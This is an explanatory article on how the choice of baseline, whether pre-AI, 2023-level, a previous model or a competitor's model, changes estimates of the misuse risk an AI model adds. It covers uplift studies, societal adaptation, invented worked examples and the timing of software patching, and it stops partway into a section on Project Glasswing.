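# Societal adaptation and the use of pre-AI baselines in judging AI risk

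## What it means to measure AI risk against a baseline

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. The main worries are that a model might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or break into important computer systems. People with bad intentions had textbooks, search engines and hacking tools long before AI, so testers usually try to work out how much danger a model adds. To do that they need a comparison case, which they call a baseline.

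A common baseline is the world before modern AI, or the technology of 2023 as a rough stand-in. Some people argue that this baseline now exaggerates the added risk because software makers, DNA suppliers and ordinary users have adapted since 2023, so a model that would have caused serious harm then might cause less today. Others answer that such defences tend to arrive late, and that a company free to choose its own baseline can choose one that makes its product look safer.

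### Marginal and absolute risk

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount of risk. If R stands for the harm one would expect in a given world over, say, a year, then:

marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(baseline world)

Absolute risk is the risk in a world with AI. Marginal risk is the difference between that risk and the risk in a baseline world, so it cannot be calculated until someone specifies what the baseline world contains.

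Older industries often set absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable. Engineers can use such limits because they have long records of how often components fail.

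AI developers have no such record. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. This is why Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk the easier of the two to measure. A comparison can be informative even when both totals are unknown. If people with a model complete a dangerous task twice as often as people without it, testers have learned something about the model, even though they still don't know how many people will attempt the task.

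Estimating expected harm requires knowing the baseline level of harm as well as how much AI changes it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a misuse scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each success does. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. Then they ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model of a given ability. Doubling the chance of success matters much more if thousands of people are trying than if almost nobody is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It recommends stating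 the increase in absolute terms, such as the number of extra deaths or dollars lost, even when measuring marginal risk.

Fraud, hacking and attempts to make weapons all happened before modern AI, so their history can serve as a baseline. Murray and colleagues note that there is no such baseline for loss of control, where an AI system itself escapes human direction. The argument over pre-AI baselines is therefore mostly about misuse.

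### How uplift studies measure the difference

The most direct way to measure what a model adds is an uplift study. Researchers recruit people, usually without expert training, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group attempts a task with the internet alone, and the other with the internet and the model. The difference between their results is the uplift. The Amazon-led paper *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as how much the model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse beyond what public tools alone allow.

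*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of this kind, run in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the web and watch videos, and 77 could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not detect a modest effect. When the researchers afterwards pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical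 task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

An uplift figure depends on the task as well as on the baseline. A second study used much the same baseline as the first but reached a very different figure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Part of the gap between the studies probably comes from the tasks, since answering a question on a screen is easier than keeping cells alive in a dish.

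In both studies, the researchers created a pre-AI baseline by having one group work without models. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use of AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of contamination among the threats to such trials, and cites interviews in which practitioners described users' changing habits and skills as a further difficulty. The more people rely on AI for ordinary work, the less a group without it represents people outside the study.

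The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to the same guidelines, OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which implies a different baseline. Gupta and colleagues found that existing studies of weapons risk differ in their baselines, their scoring and their definition of a non-expert, and they ask researchers to state the baseline explicitly.

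These trials also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial still thought it had usefully settled a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI. Later trials can measure new models against that baseline.

The laboratory trial also did not test defences against misuse, which matters a good deal for the dispute over baselines. It took AI away from one group and left everything else as it was in 2025. Participants in both groups chose their materials from the study's own inventory, and the result does not depend on whether a commercial supplier would have refused a suspicious order or whether anyone would have noticed what they were doing. An uplift study of this sort measures how a model changes a person's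 ability, but not how much harm that ability then causes, which depends on those defences.

### The possible baselines

Williams and colleagues list several baselines that are in use or under discussion for AI: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can completely change how risky a model appears.

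Suppose 1,000 untrained people each attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure. With books and search engines, 10 would succeed. With the chatbots of 2023, 12 would. The number would rise to 40 with a developer's previous model, 58 with a competitor's model already on the market, and 60 with the developer's new model.

| Baseline | Successes in the baseline case | Successes with the new model | Difference |
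|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Technology of 2023 | 12 | 60 | 48 |
| Developer's last model | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Competitor's model | 58 | 60 | 2 |

The new model produces six times as many successes as the first baseline, and most people would call it dangerous on that basis. It produces only two more per thousand than the last baseline, a difference too small for most trials to detect. The model is the same in every row and the arithmetic is correct, but the comparisons measure different things. The increase of 50 is the change due to AI as a whole, while the increase of 2 is the change this developer would prevent by withholding this model while everyone kept using the competitor's.

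That last condition may not hold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw quickly, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. If the competitor's model in the example is open-weight, the 58 successes will remain possible. If it is closed, the competitor could restrict it next month, and the new model's contribution would then look much closer to 20 or 50. The paper also says that comparing one language model with another can be useful, but warns against making it the only comparison.

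Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' published safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline applied. A year earlier, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had noted that even when a baseline includes current AI, it may be unclear whether that means the company's own models or only those of its competitors.

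The year 2023 is a slightly awkward marker for "pre-AI" because ChatGPT was already public by then. Williams and colleagues describe one version of the 2023 baseline in which people have the models available that year. Including those models makes a difference of only two successes in the invented example, but it could matter more for tasks that early chatbots already did well, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email.

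The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, drew a different distinction in a 2025 report. Under "static historical standards", a developer sets the acceptable level of risk at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts it. Under "marginal risk assessment", the developer considers what its model adds to everything already possible at the time of release. Williams and colleagues use "marginal" more broadly, so that it also covers a comparison with 2023. Clearer terms are a fixed baseline, which stays at its date, and a rolling baseline, which moves forward with each release to include the AI models already available. A pre-AI baseline is a fixed baseline set before modern AI.

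The Forum saw drawbacks in both fixed standards and rolling baselines. A fixed standard is consistent and easy to check against, but it can hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead. It also doesn't account for changes in threats over time, some of which are unrelated to AI. A rolling baseline does account for these changes, but it may allow risk creep, in which total risk grows through many small additions that are each acceptable on their own.

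Rolling baselines are also used outside AI. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Transport has tended to get safer over the decades, so its rolling baseline has tended to make the rule stricter. With AI, a rolling baseline can become more lenient, because each generation of models can do more than the last, and how much harm the added capability causes depends on what the rest of society has done in the meantime.

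### Adaptation and safeguards

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of measures that can reduce the harm a model does, based on where they act in the chain of events leading to harm. In that chain, somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a harmful way, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Measures at the first two steps change the capability itself or who can get it. These include developers' safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who break the rules.

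Societal adaptation covers the later steps. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected harm from a capability while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, emails tailored to trick particular employees into giving up access. The target company can reduce the expected harm without changing what the AI model can do. It can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to mount. It can train staff to recognise such messages and limit how many people have access to sensitive files, so that fewer attacks succeed. It can also plant misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in comes away with less.

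Bernardi and colleagues compare the distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Societies have often adapted to older technologies too. Pedestrian deaths on British roads rose, then fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, while cars remained in use.

A safeguard protects against misuse of the model it is attached to, and people who download an open-weight model can often remove it. Societal adaptation, such as a better-trained workforce or patched computers, offers some protection whichever model an attacker uses, including models with no safeguards. A developer that cites its own refusals and monitoring is therefore making a claim about its product. If it cites adaptation, it is making a claim about the rest of society, and the objection to pre-AI baselines rests on this second kind of claim.

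Some risk frameworks already treat society's defences as a separate factor. One is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It weighs a model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which they would do so against "societal resilience", the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Under this framework, the same capability can exceed the threshold for unacceptable risk in one society but not in another, depending on resilience at the time of release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add that open-weight models can strengthen society's defences by giving defenders tools to run and adapt, provided that defenders improve faster than attackers.

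Moving a baseline from 2023 to the present therefore adds both the AI models that attackers can now use and whatever defences people have built since. A tester can update only one of these, for example by comparing a new model with today's society without modern AI. The control group in a laboratory trial roughly represents that society, but only for the part of the task that takes place in the laboratory. The 60 successes in the invented example occurred in the laboratory, and how many of them would end in real harm depends on suppliers, software updates, rules and habits. If those have changed since 2023, a comparison with 2023 may no longer be informative.

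## The argument that a pre-AI comparison overstates the risk

The objection to pre-AI baselines has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm that a capability causes depends on society's defences as well as on what the capability lets an attacker do.
2. Those defences have improved since 2023, partly in response to AI.
3. The improvements prevent more of the harm that people do with AI than of the harm they would do without it.
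4. A comparison with 2023 counts what attackers have gained since then but leaves out what defenders have gained.
5. The comparison therefore overstates the risk that AI adds today.

Supporters of a rolling baseline also argue that a developer should count only the risk its new model adds to that of the AI models already on the market, because those models will stay there whatever the developer decides. This argument is independent of the one about adaptation, although the two often appear together.

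Most people who have defended these premises were writing about how to reduce harm from AI and took no position on baselines.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide societal adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt, either by keeping attackers from something they need or by threatening them with punishment. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

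One of their examples is someone who uses AI to fake recordings of politicians before an election. Governments can make such interference a crime, and social media companies can ask users to prove that they are human. Both measures are forms of avoidance. Public awareness campaigns and software that detects AI-generated content are defences, since they make voters less likely to believe the fakes. If the fakes mislead many voters anyway, an impartial investigation can restore some trust, and in an extreme case the government can hold the election again.

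These categories fit the risk model that Murray and colleagues use, in which:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Avoidance lowers the number of attackers or attempts, defence lowers the chance of success, and remedy lowers the damage. These quantities are multiplied together, so a defence that halves the chance of success can cancel out an AI model that doubles the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same method to cyberattacks and separates AI's effects on how well attacks work, how many there are and which targets they reach. A breakdown like this helps show which kind of adaptation would offset the added risk. For example, training staff to spot phishing emails may lower the success rate, but it won't stop attackers from sending more.

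Bernardi and colleagues argue that governments and companies should invest in adaptation, mainly because controlling AI capabilities directly gets harder as costs fall. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If dangerous capabilities are going to spread anyway, society needs protection that doesn't depend on the developer.

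Bernardi and colleagues are more cautious about whether society will adapt in time. Some adaptation happens spontaneously, but most takes planning and effort. Someone has to notice the risk, choose a response, put it in place and check that it works, and the process can stall at any of these points. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and some of the damage may be permanent. They give good reasons to think adaptation can reduce harm, but much less reason to think it already has. They support the argument's first premise but do not argue for a rolling baseline.

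### Resilience as the main protection

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that the main protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing. Only the attacker's own program contains the harmful plan, and it may give the model one innocent-looking task at a time. Email filters, browser warnings and limits on what an intruder can reach work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the stages where people buy materials and suppliers screen orders.

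They conclude that anyone measuring AI risk should look at the offence-defence balance in each field, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, rather than at offensive capability alone. This is close to the complaint that a comparison with 2023 counts only the attackers' gains.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their historical evidence from computer security. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they recall that worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage on the early internet. Software companies improved their browsers, operating systems and patching, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Later, automated tools that anyone could download began to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than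 attackers from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models would require extraordinary restrictions if society could adapt to that change.

They admit that the earlier changes were "not smooth or painless". For a while attackers had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk because they lack good defences. They describe the American government's resilience efforts so far as underwhelming.

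These admissions make the essay hard to use as evidence that today's risk is lower than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build defences that in many places do not exist yet, and an assessor can subtract only the harm that existing defences prevent. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they describe how society can protect itself but do not say which baseline to use.

### Putting defences into a risk assessment

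Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the general idea into a procedure. They were interested in open foundation models, meaning general-purpose open-weight models. Their framework asks an assessor to do six things:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
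3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They wrote that these six could not by themselves establish that open models increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

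They then worked through two cases of their own and reached opposite results. The first was the use of AI to find flaws in software, where they judged the added risk from open models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, but defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and AI could make those tools better.

The second case was sexual images of people made without their consent. People could already make these with software such as Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had made over 100,000 of them using simpler techniques. Open models made it much easier for people without special skills to create images of a specific person. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could recall them, and websites that removed the images could not stop people from sharing them privately. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues considered the added risk substantial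 and defence difficult in this case. A general claim that society has adapted to AI would therefore be misleading for at least one of the two cases.

The judgement about software flaws depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the offence-defence balance not shifting dramatically as models improved. AI models have become far better at finding flaws since March 2024, so an assessor today would have to check those conditions again.

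In the fifth step of their framework, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also ask assessors to forecast how defences will evolve, which is reasonable because people may use an open model for years. But an assessor can then lower the estimate of harm by counting defences that nobody has built. If a new patch or law takes a year to arrive, it prevents nothing during that year. The outcome depends partly on what the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in leading models and its wide availability.

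The framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues allows an assessor to compare an open model with a baseline of older technology, closed models or some other reference point. It permits a rolling baseline but does not require one.

In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues make society's resilience part of the threshold for unacceptable risk. To judge resilience, an assessor might look at whether schools teach people to recognise misinformation, whether organisations use AI to detect cyberattacks, and whether DNA suppliers have to check the sequences customers order. A country that introduced all of these measures could accept a model it would have rejected a year earlier. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, which leaves the assessor much discretion.

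They also come closest of these authors to defending a rolling baseline outright. They recommend comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models, and they consider the added risk minimal if the release only reproduces something already cheap and accessible. But they caution that people can modify an open-weight model after its release, so a comparison on the release date cannot show how much harm the model will do. They also say developers should review whether small increases in risk are adding up.

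### Separating attackers' AI from society's defences

Moving the baseline from 2023 to the present updates both attackers' AI and society's defences. To separate their effects, it helps to write the risk as R(a, d), where a is the AI that attackers can use and d is the state of society's defences. Each can be old or new, which gives four possible worlds. The following numbers of incidents a year are invented:

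| | Old defences | Today's defences |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI for attackers | R(old, old) = 10 | R(old, new) = 4 |
| Today's AI for attackers | R(new, old) = 30 | R(new, new) = 12 |

Only two of these worlds ever exist. The past world had 10 incidents a year, and the present one has 12. An assessor has to estimate the number of incidents in the other two.

There are three ways to calculate what AI adds:

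- With defences frozen in the past: R(new, old) − R(old, old) = 30 − 10 = 20
- With today's defences on both sides: R(new, new) − R(old, new) = 12 − 4 = 8
- As a before-and-after difference: R(new, new) − R(old, old) = 12 − 10 = 2

The figure of 20 is the harm that AI would add if nobody had adapted. It overstates the present risk because today's defences would stop many of those incidents. The figure of 8 is the harm that attackers' access to AI adds in today's society, assuming society would have had the same defences without AI. So 8 describes today's risk from AI better than 20 does, and the objection to pre-AI baselines is correct to that extent.

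The figure of 2 combines two largely unrelated changes: AI added 8 incidents, and better defences cut the number that would have happened without AI by 6, from 10 to 4. It is the most tempting figure to use because it requires only counting incidents then and now, not guessing about hypothetical worlds. But a developer that reported it as the risk from AI would be taking credit for the work of software engineers, DNA suppliers and police. A simple comparison between 2023 and today can therefore understate the risk from AI, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. A pre-AI comparison overstates the risk only if the assessor imagines today's AI in a society with pre-AI defences.

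It is often hard to tell whether a company does this. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for models that can help design new chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That fixes a at 2023 but doesn't specify d. The threshold concerns what a team can do with the model, so society's defences hardly affect whether a model reaches it.

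An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), was more explicit. It sorted models into safety levels, with stricter protections at the higher ones. Anthropic said in a footnote that a model might later move down a level if biological or cyber defences improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. Other companies' language models did not count towards that availability, because Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". In the notation used here, the company was prepared to update d but refused to update the AI part of a. Anthropic has since replaced this policy, but it shows that a developer can take adaptation into account without adopting a rolling baseline.

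### When better defences do not shrink the difference

In the table, AI triples the number of incidents under either set of defences, from 10 to 30 and from 4 to 12. Today's defences stop 60% of all attacks, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The added risk falls from 20 to 8 because there are fewer successful attacks for AI to multiply. An uplift study that found a threefold improvement in 2023 could therefore find the same improvement today, even if society had become much safer since. This is one more reason to state increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends.

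Real defences may work better against some attackers than others. For example, an email filter that looks for bad spelling and clumsy phrasing might catch most phishing written by careless criminals but very little of what a language model writes. With this filter, R(old, new) might be 2 and R(new, new) might be 25. Total incidents have fallen from 30 to 25, but the number that AI adds has risen from 20 to 23, because the filter prevents fewer incidents when attackers use AI. Using the old figure of 20 would therefore understate the added risk.

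The argument therefore depends on the third premise, that defences prevent more of the harm done with AI than of the harm done without it. In symbols, the drop from R(new, old) to R(new, new) must exceed the drop from R(old, old) to R(old, new). The premise will usually hold for a defence that works the same way however the attacker got help. For example, a supplier that refuses to sell a dangerous DNA sequence refuses every buyer, whether or not they used AI. The premise is less certain for defences that rely on recognising an attack, since AI can change what an attack looks like. Evidence that society has become safer overall does not show whether the premise holds.

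Defences are also uneven, as Kapoor and Narayanan's list of poorly defended institutions suggests, but the example assumes a single level of protection across society. If half of the attacks fell on organisations that have not improved their defences and half on organisations with today's best protection, AI would add 10 incidents in the first group (half of 20) and 4 in the second (half of 8), for a total of 14. An assessor who looked only at large technology companies would estimate 8.

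Uneven readiness is a particularly serious problem for the idea that resilience determines whether a model is acceptable. An open-weight model reaches every country at about the same time, and a developer cannot release its parameters only to the societies that are ready. If attackers move from well-defended organisations to badly defended ones, the average level of protection will also overstate how much harm society avoids.

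### Counting the models already available

Suppose a developer already sells a model, and attackers using it cause 11 incidents a year under today's defences. The developer's newest model would raise the number to 12. Today's AI adds 8 incidents compared with a world without modern AI, but the newest model adds only 1 compared with a world that already has the earlier model.

Updating society's defences lowered the figure from 20 to 8, and updating the attackers' AI lowers it from 8 to 1. The second step requires a reason to treat the earlier model as a fixed part of the world. Evidence about patches, screening or public habits can't justify it, because it would be the same kind of step even if society had not adapted at all.

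The best reason to use the earlier model as the baseline is that nobody can withdraw it if it is open-weight, so the 11 incidents will happen whether or not the developer releases something new. Withholding the newest model prevents 1 incident a year, which is the number the developer needs to decide whether to release it.

The reasoning is weaker for closed models. If the earlier and newest models both run on company servers, and the newest can do everything the earlier one can, withdrawing the earlier one alone would prevent nothing, because attackers would switch to the newest. Withdrawing the newest alone would prevent 1 incident, and withdrawing both would prevent 8. Each company can truthfully say that its own model makes little difference while the other is available, but a regulator who relied on the figure of 1 would miss most of the harm that restricting both could prevent.

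Companies have given reasons of this kind for considering competitors' models. Williams and colleagues report that by 2025 OpenAI had argued in its safety framework that a rival's poorly protected model would limit how much OpenAI could reduce risk through its own safeguards. Anthropic said in its framework that relaxing its safeguards in such a situation would add only a small amount of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, and Meta asked whether a model allows outcomes that existing tools, including other leading models, do not. These policies endorse a rolling baseline more directly than anything in the academic work on adaptation, and they are based on what other companies have released.

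Anthropic made the point more broadly in its 2026 policy. It argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. The company said this situation had not yet arisen. The policy also uses AI models from 2023 as its example of a baseline for measuring a dangerous capability. A developer can thus judge a model's danger against a fixed baseline and still consider competitors when deciding how to respond.

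Even when the earlier model is permanent, a second one can add more risk than a simple comparison suggests. Williams and colleagues identify two conditions for the total risk to stay the same. First, risk must not grow with the number of people using risky models. This condition fails for accidents such as harmful medical advice, which become more common with more users. Second, risks must not compound. Two models with slightly different strengths might be more dangerous together than either is alone, so testing only the newest model could miss some of the risk it adds.

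A developer might also argue that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, so the harm is coming anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A prediction about a competitor is a much weaker reason for updating a baseline than a model that people have already downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should not justify an open-weight release even by comparing it with the previous one, since the total risk could keep growing.

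### Defences that exist only because of AI

The figure of 8 depends on the assumption that society would have today's defences even if attackers had no modern AI. That is plausible for routine improvements such as software patches, which companies were releasing long before ChatGPT and would have kept releasing. It is less plausible for a law that politicians passed because they were worried about AI, or for a security tool that is itself an AI model.

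If none of the new defences would exist without AI, then R(old, new) describes a world that could never have happened. The realistic world without AI is R(old, old), with 10 incidents a year and no spending on new defences, while the world with AI has 12 incidents a year and spending on those defences. In this case, the before-and-after difference of 2, which was misleading earlier, correctly measures the change in incidents due to AI as a whole. It does not measure AI's full burden on society, which also includes the spending on defences.

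Suppose the money and effort society spends on the new defences each year are as great a loss as 5 incidents. Then AI's total harm is equivalent to 7 incidents a year, because there are 2 more actual incidents and the defences add the equivalent of 5. If the defences add the equivalent of 6, the total is 8, which matches the earlier figure. If they add more than that, the earlier figure was too low. Counting the benefit of AI-driven defences without their cost always makes AI look safer than it is.

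The burden of adapting to AI goes beyond spending on software licences and salaries. Hospitals may have to take computers offline for repairs, legitimate researchers may wait longer for DNA orders, and ordinary people may have to prove their identity more often. Most of this burden falls on people other than AI developers. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay lists the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience. That may be a good reason for a government to prefer resilience to restrictions on companies, but it also means that a company assessing its own model has no natural reason to count the burden on others.

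In practice, only some of today's defences would have appeared without AI. An assessor could try to estimate how good society's defences would be today in a world without AI. If that world had 7 incidents a year, between the old 10 and today's 4, AI would be responsible for 5 more incidents plus the cost of whatever defences it made necessary. Nobody can observe this world, so the estimate will be uncertain, and a small change in assumptions could change it a lot.

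The problem is smaller for a single new release. Defences built in response to earlier models will remain if the developer withholds the next one. The comparison is then between the newest model and the previous one, with today's defences in both cases, unless the newest model would itself help defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this possibility in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that if developers made their models useless for finding software flaws, people protecting important systems would lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

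In that case, withholding a model changes both a and d. Suppose that without the newest model, defenders would find fewer flaws, and attackers using the earlier model would cause 13 incidents a year instead of 11. Releasing the newest model would bring the total to 12, preventing 1 incident a year. This depends on defenders getting and using the model before attackers do. A developer could claim this benefit for any model that is good at finding flaws, so it would need evidence that hospitals and software companies are fixing more of them.

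### The same dispute in climate economics

Economists have had a similar argument about farming in a warmer climate. Early studies estimated how much less farmers' existing crops would yield in hotter weather, with little allowance for adaptation. *The Impact of Global Warming on Agriculture* (Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Shaw, 1994) instead compared farmland prices across almost 3,000 American counties. Farmers in hot places had already chosen crops and methods to suit the heat, so the price of their land reflected adaptation. The estimated damage from warming was much lower than in the earlier studies, and in one version warming brought a benefit. *Adaptation to Climate Change* (Burke and Emerick, 2016) compared American counties that had warmed at different rates over recent decades. It found that adaptation had offset less than half of the short-term damage that extreme heat does to crop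 yields, and more likely none of it. These results can both be true, because land prices reflect a very long period of adjustment and the later study covers only a couple of decades. The farmers in that study adapted no faster even though they could see the weather and had every financial reason to respond. In the invented example, the land-price method corresponds to assuming that today's defences are already in place, which gives 8. If software companies, DNA suppliers and the public have responded to AI as slowly as those farmers responded to heat, the true figure is still close to 20.

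## How software defenders respond: finding, patching and installing

Software companies can respond to a new threat much faster than farmers can respond to heat. They can fix a flaw within days and send the fix to all their customers over the internet. Security researchers keep dated public records of flaws and fixes, so progress is easier to measure than in most fields. If better defences have already reduced the risk from AI in any field, computer security is a likely one.

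### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers did not intend, such as read private files. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps defenders have to take. Someone has to find the flaw. Programmers then write a patch, test that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it. Finally, everyone who runs the program has to install the new version, because the patch protects only those who do.

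After finding the flaw, an attacker only needs an exploit, meaning a working way to take advantage of the flaw, before striking. The attacker doesn't have to test the exploit on every kind of computer or persuade millions of people to install it. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the attacker will finish first unless the defender has some other advantage.

Releasing a patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes, because comparing the old and new versions of the program often shows where the flaw was. According to Landolt and colleagues, turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

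Published descriptions of flaws help attackers in much the same way. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) recounts an April 2024 experiment in which an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is a better guide to how much a description helps than to what AI can do today.

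People who install a new patch immediately are safer from every attacker. People who wait may be in more danger than before, because attackers who knew nothing of the flaw can now learn about it, and those with good AI models can learn fastest. The argument against pre-AI baselines requires patches to reduce the harm that AI adds. They do so once installed, but may increase that harm until then.

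A simplified version of the model by Landolt and colleagues shows how much the timing matters. Let D be the damage that attackers would do each day if nobody had installed the patch. As more people install it, the daily damage falls in proportion to the share of computers still exposed. If installation proceeds steadily and takes T days, and attackers have an exploit t days after the patch comes out, then:

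total damage after release = D × (T − t)² / 2T

Suppose installation takes 30 days. If attackers need 14 days to work out an exploit, the total damage is about 4.3 × D, or roughly what they would do in four days with every computer exposed. If they need only a few hours, the total is close to 15 × D, three and a half times as much. Defenders would have to finish installing in about eight and a half days to bring the damage back down to 4.3 × D. Writing patches faster would not reduce this damage, but it would shorten the time during which attackers who already know about a flaw can use it freely.

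Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the program, and publish it after a deadline, which has usually been 90 days. Landolt and colleagues describe an older economic model in which the best deadline gives maintainers enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make them hurry. They argue that the practice works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, maintainers must fix it before someone else finds it, and attackers must take long enough to learn from the patch that most users can install it first. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet.

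### The case for adaptation: Project Glasswing and Firefox

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The aim was for these organisations to repair important software before attackers had a model as good. Game-theoretic work by Landolt and colleagues supports giving defenders such a head start. Commey (2026) adds, in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, that it helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute.

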